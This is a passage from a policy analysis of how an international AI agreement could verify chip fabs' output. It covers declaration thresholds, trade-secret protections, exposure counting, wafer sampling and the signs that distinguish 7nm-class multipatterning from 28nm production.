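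Beijing might welcome the rule at first, since it would learn about its rivals' output without disclosing its own. But China would have no agreed way to answer an accusation about SMIC. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes cooperative verification as a process in which one state tries to demonstrate its compliance and another examines the evidence. With nothing to declare, China couldn't demonstrate its compliance this way, and Washington would have good reason to keep its export controls. The rule would also apply to China as soon as one of its logic fabs installed an EUV machine, so Beijing could see it as a penalty for catching up.

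Taiwan and South Korea would have the strongest grounds for complaint. Neither would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft, yet TSMC and Samsung would have to open their most valuable plants to inspectors, some of whom might be Chinese nationals. Both governments would probably insist that SMIC accept the same terms.

Under a 16/14nm rule, both leading powers would have fabs to declare. An immersion rule would fall most heavily on China, which would have about a third of the declared sites, more than any other country. Most of them would have nothing to do with AI, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that the rule's real purpose was to map its chip industry.

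### Trade secrets

The most serious objection to inspecting advanced fabs at all, raised by Harack and colleagues, is that inspections could expose trade secrets. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia keep their lead partly through these secrets, and their governments would treat losing them as an economic and perhaps a military risk. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition from the companies and states involved unless someone develops a way to verify production without revealing the secrets.

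The verification they have in mind is much more demanding than what a declaration rule would require. They want each side to be sure that a chip contains no hidden circuit that could defeat the agreement's controls. Inspectors would need to know the chip's design and follow its manufacture closely, whereas a test of measured features needs only a few damaged dies.

Even so, an inspector in a fab can learn more than the rule requires. They can infer something about the process from the ratio of etching machines to lithography machines, and learn a company's expansion plans from the number of machines on order. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspecting data centres because an inspector there sees little beyond the building's layout and hardware, but in a fab these are part of what the company keeps secret.

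Arms control agreements usually protect confidential information through managed access, in which the host admits inspectors but controls what they can see. Harack and colleagues point to nuclear inspections that relied on covering sensitive objects, restricting routes through a building, or weighing and measuring an object from the outside. In a fab, the operator could cover the control screens that show process recipes and let inspectors read only serial numbers and exposure counters.

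The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model. American inspectors checked missiles as they left a Soviet plant, using equipment designed to reveal only whether each one complied. An equivalent for fabs might be a sealed microscope that measures a wafer and reports only whether its tightest wires have a pitch of 70 nm or less. No such instrument is known to exist. Harack and colleagues note that work on the INF equipment began years before the treaty was signed, so negotiators who expected to need such a microscope would have to start its development early.

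Cryptography could protect production records in a similar way. A fab's computers log every step each wafer goes through. Each day, the operator could run the log through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that is practically impossible to reproduce from an altered file, and give the authority only the string. Months later, inspectors could pick a few wafers at random and ask for their records. If the operator had altered those records, the strings would no longer match. Harack and colleagues propose this method for computing data, but it would work for other data too. A matching string shows only that a record has not changed since the operator submitted the string, so inspectors would still have to compare some records with real wafers.

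### Car chips and reluctant states

A wide rule could also waste inspectors' time. If 90 fabs were declarable and only 30 could make 16/14nm chips, inspectors who split their time evenly among all 90 would spend two-thirds of it on plants with no direct relevance to AI.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handles a similar problem by grading sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the threat they pose, and how the length and intensity of an inspection depend on the schedule. The OPCW makes about 240 inspections of industrial plants a year, although several thousand plants are open to inspection. Under a similar system, most fabs with immersion machines would submit only the short equipment report, and inspectors would concentrate on the fabs that make advanced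 logic.

The number of visits would then be modest. If inspectors visited 30 advanced fabs every month and a random third of the other 60 once a year, they would make 380 visits a year. Baker reports that the IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, across roughly 700 nuclear facilities. The fab visits would be about 13 percent of that number.

Permanent monitoring would be much harder to extend to more fabs. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at one missile plant. At that level, 30 fabs would need 900 inspectors and 90 fabs would need 2,700, all with some knowledge of chipmaking. Cameras could replace many of them, but even then, permanent teams make sense only at the fabs that produce AI chips.

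Visits also need not interrupt production much. Baker assumes that the average nuclear plant loses two days of output a year to IAEA inspections. Two lost days would cost a fab with $5 billion in annual sales about $27 million. Nuclear plants tend to stop because inspectors have to take a physical inventory of the fuel. But a fab could keep running while inspectors read counters or removed a few wafers, so its losses should be far smaller.

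States such as Germany and Singapore would still have reason to object, because they would have to pass laws letting foreign inspectors into private factories even though their fabs make no AI accelerators. The short report would again help, because states would have to disclose little. The locations of these fabs are already public, and the authority could keep the number and models of their machines confidential. Baker notes that in the nuclear case, nearly all states agreed to report where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

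However, a short report with no right of inspection would be too weak. The IAEA's standard agreements let it request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but by custom it needs credible evidence of a violation first, so it rarely requests one. If the authority needed proof that a 28nm fab was making 7nm chips before it could visit, it would already have to know what the visit was meant to find out. The agreement should let inspectors visit any reported site at short notice on reasonable suspicion. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse such challenge inspections to enter sites that interest it for other reasons, so the agreement would also have to limit what inspectors can examine.

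A wide rule would weaken the threat to halt chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten reserve for the worst case. That threat is believable against a dozen fabs, but not against 90, many of which supply carmakers. Even if other fabs also had to report, the right to halt production would have to stay limited to advanced lines.

### Counting what a fab produces

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors can estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or the number of its lithography machines. It adds that EUV machines would make it relatively easy to tell what kinds of chips a site can produce. Inspectors can learn much less about this from an immersion machine.

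A fab with 20 immersion machines running at half their theoretical maximum would make about 24 million exposures a year. If a 28nm wafer needs 10 immersion exposures and a 7nm-class wafer needs 40 (figures chosen only for illustration), the fab could make 2.4 million 28nm wafers or 600,000 7nm-class wafers a year. Since 3,000 to 6,000 wafers could supply a training run the size of Grok 4's, an upper limit of 600,000 is too high to rule out that the fab is making enough chips for one.

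The count is more useful when inspectors compare it with the fab's reported output. They can multiply the number of wafers reported for each process by the exposures each wafer needs, then add the results to get the number of exposures the machines should have made. If the machines have made many more, the operator has to explain the difference. Nuclear inspectors do a similar check when they compare the material entering a plant with the material leaving it.

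Even a well-run fab cannot account for every exposure, because engineers print test wafers and redo exposures that went wrong. If inspectors could account for all but 1 percent of exposures, the 20 machines would still have 240,000 unexplained exposures a year, enough for 6,000 7nm-class wafers. The method would detect a fab that had converted a substantial part of its capacity, but it could not rule out that a fab had made the wafers for one large training run. The 12 wafers that could reach the limit in MIRI's draft would account for 0.002 percent of the exposures.

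Inspectors would need instruments on the machines to obtain these counts. Baker suggests fitting monitors to chipmaking machines, or to their power supply, to detect under-reported output. An exposure counter works equally well on DUV and EUV machines, but covering DUV would require more counters, since ASML and Nikon have probably sold more than a thousand immersion machines in total. It would therefore be sensible to monitor the immersion machines in advanced fabs continuously and check the rest during visits.

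Baker proposes comparing a fab's material purchases with its declared output as an independent check, and Barnett and colleagues give silicon wafers as an example of a material to control. Purchases of blank wafers show how much a fab makes, but not whether it makes 28nm or 7nm chips, because both start on the same 300 mm discs. Photoresist purchases are more informative because a fab uses some resist for every exposure. If its purchases of immersion resist rise much faster than its wafer purchases, it is probably exposing each wafer more times. Khan lists Japan, the United States and South Korea as the main sources of this resist, so the authority could get records from a small number of sellers outside China. This check would stop working if Chinese companies learned to make enough of the resist.

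Baker's other method is continuous perimeter monitoring, in which inspectors watch everything that enters or leaves, in person or by camera. It does not depend on the type of lithography machine, so it works as well at a DUV fab as at an EUV fab. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could limit the total number of AI chips made each year, which requires a count of finished wafers, and perimeter monitoring would provide one. But at a fab that makes both 28nm and 7nm-class chips, inspectors could not tell the two kinds of wafer apart on camera, so they would have to take samples.

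### How many wafers to sample

Baker gives a formula for the number of items that inspectors must check at random to find at least one violation. If a fraction M/N of the items violate the rules and inspectors want to find one with probability p, the number of samples is

ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Suppose a fab that claims to make only 28nm chips has 80,000 wafers in progress, and 2,000 of them are 7nm-class. Inspectors would need to examine 91 wafers to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 7nm-class wafers. If only 24 were 7nm-class, inspectors would need to examine about 7,700.

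Checking 91 wafers is practical. Fabs already use electron microscopes that measure lines on unfinished wafers without damaging them, and one measurement takes minutes. Inspectors would have to confirm that the operator's microscope was giving true readings, or bring their own. Checking 7,700 wafers would take weeks, so random sampling, like exposure counting, can detect industrial-scale production but not a single carrier of wafers. Catching a very small batch would depend more on tracking chips through packaging and on controls at data centres.

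### Undeclared machines and undeclared fabs

To find undeclared machines inside a declared fab, Baker proposes searching the site, checking the building against its declared layout, monitoring purchases, and watching the perimeter for machine parts. An immersion machine is easy to spot once an inspector is in the right room, but it is hard to know how many there should be.

ASML's sales records can show which fabs have EUV machines, but no single company's records can do this for immersion machines. The authority would need to inventory them by serial number when the agreement began, then reconcile that list with the records of ASML, Nikon and the second-hand dealers.

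An inventory of DUV machines would have to be very accurate. An error of 1 percent across the estimated 340 machines in Chinese fabs would leave three or four unaccounted for, perhaps enough to make a year's worth of Huawei's accelerator dies. Inspectors would therefore have reason to investigate a missing machine, although it cannot make chips without a cleanroom and hundreds of other tools.

Other records can narrow the search. Khan lists several kinds of equipment that come from only a few countries, including resist-processing machines from Japan and atomic layer etching machines from the United States, Japan and Britain. Fabs need resist-processing machines alongside their immersion scanners, so if a site bought the processing machines but declared no scanners, the authority would know to check that site for scanners.

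Secret fabs seem less of a worry than secret machines. Baker would look for secret fabs using national intelligence, including satellites, and suppliers' sales records, then use challenge inspections to settle suspicions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for spotting fab construction. A DUV fab is about as visible from above as an EUV fab of the same size.

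A satellite image cannot show which process a fab runs. Barnett and colleagues propose using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down, which is much easier to see. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking EUV machines to identify all the relevant chip fabs. With DUV, inspectors would already know where most of the relevant fabs are, but they would have to work out which ones had changed what they make.

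Intelligence agencies may learn about such a change before inspectors do, but a government that reveals its evidence may also expose its source, a dilemma Harack and colleagues describe. The United States could act on its own information when it halted shipments to two Hua Hong plants in April 2026, but an international authority would need evidence it could show to China. A right to visit would let it follow up on a secret tip and collect such evidence.

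Inspectors could also interview people who work in fabs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this and estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. It would be unusual for a 28nm plant to hire an engineer who had spent years combining the steps of SAQP. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about interviews when the stakes are high, because a state could let inspectors meet only staff it trusts. Interviews would therefore be more useful for finding reasons to investigate a fab than for clearing it.

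Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring stops once the technical body has satisfactorily overseen the closure or conversion of a chip production facility. Converting an EUV fab to ordinary chips might involve removing its EUV machines, but a DUV fab could switch from 7nm to 28nm and keep every machine. Its equipment report should continue after the conversion so that the authority can notice if the fab switches back.

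### Telling 7nm-class work from 28nm work

Multipatterning leaves many traces in a fab's records and on its wafers. The table compares an ordinary 28nm process with a 7nm-class process made without EUV. The values are approximate, and the 28nm figure for tolerable misalignment assumes that the tolerance is proportional to the wiring pitch.

| Sign | 28nm | 7nm-class without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography steps per wafer | 40 to 50 | More than 80 |
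| Steps to form the tightest lines | One exposure, one or two etches | One exposure, up to two spacer depositions and six etches, then cuts |
| Tolerable misalignment | About 8 nm | About 3.6 nm |
| Time in the fab at one day per lithography step | Six to seven weeks | More than eleven weeks |
| Tightest wiring pitch | 90 nm | 36 to 40 nm |
| Transistors | Flat | Fins |

**Exposures per wafer** are the easiest sign to monitor continuously, because the machines already record them. The ratio of exposures to finished wafers should rise well before the first advanced chips leave the fab. But a rise could also mean that the fab has started a more complicated 28nm product or had to repeat many exposures that month. It is more telling if a wafer returns to an immersion machine several times for the same layer, because 28nm production rarely requires this.

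**Repeated depositions and etches** could show inspectors that a fab uses spacer patterning (SADP or SAQP), which exposure counts can understate. Inspectors would need to know which layer they were looking at, because ordinary 28nm transistors also have spacers beside their gates, though a 28nm process does not use spacers to multiply its wires. Memory fabs also use SADP and SAQP, so this sign is useful only on a logic line.

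**Overlay measurements** are more numerous and have tighter limits when a fab uses multipatterning. A layer made with two exposures has one alignment to check, and a layer made with four has six. A fab that rejects wafers for a 4 nm error is probably not making 28nm chips. It may also send each wafer back to the same lithography machine for every critical exposure to keep the misalignment small. Overlay records are commercially sensitive, but inspectors would need only the limit at which the fab rejects a wafer, not the full measurements.

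The time a wafer spends in the fab is the weakest of these signs. Fabs rush urgent orders and leave others in a queue, so a slow 28nm wafer can take as long as a fast 7nm one. A steady rise in the average time would justify little more than a closer look.

Chip teardowns provide the strongest evidence, and TechInsights' teardown of the Kirin 9030 shows that outsiders can do them without access to the fab. But someone has to obtain the chip first. Huawei sells phones to the public, whereas a state that made accelerators for a prohibited training run would not put them on sale. The agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to take dies from the production line.

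Harack and colleagues point out that no known technique can image a complete advanced chip without destroying it, or prove that two chips are identical. This makes it seriously difficult to find a hidden circuit, but much less difficult to identify the process used to make a chip. One die with fins and a 40 nm wiring pitch proves that someone made advanced logic. If inspectors took the die from a wafer still in production, they also know where it was made. A die without those features doesn't rule out advanced logic on the next wafer, so inspectors would have to keep sampling.

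Monthly visits would be frequent enough, because a 7nm-class wafer that spends more than eleven weeks in the fab would be there for at least two visits.
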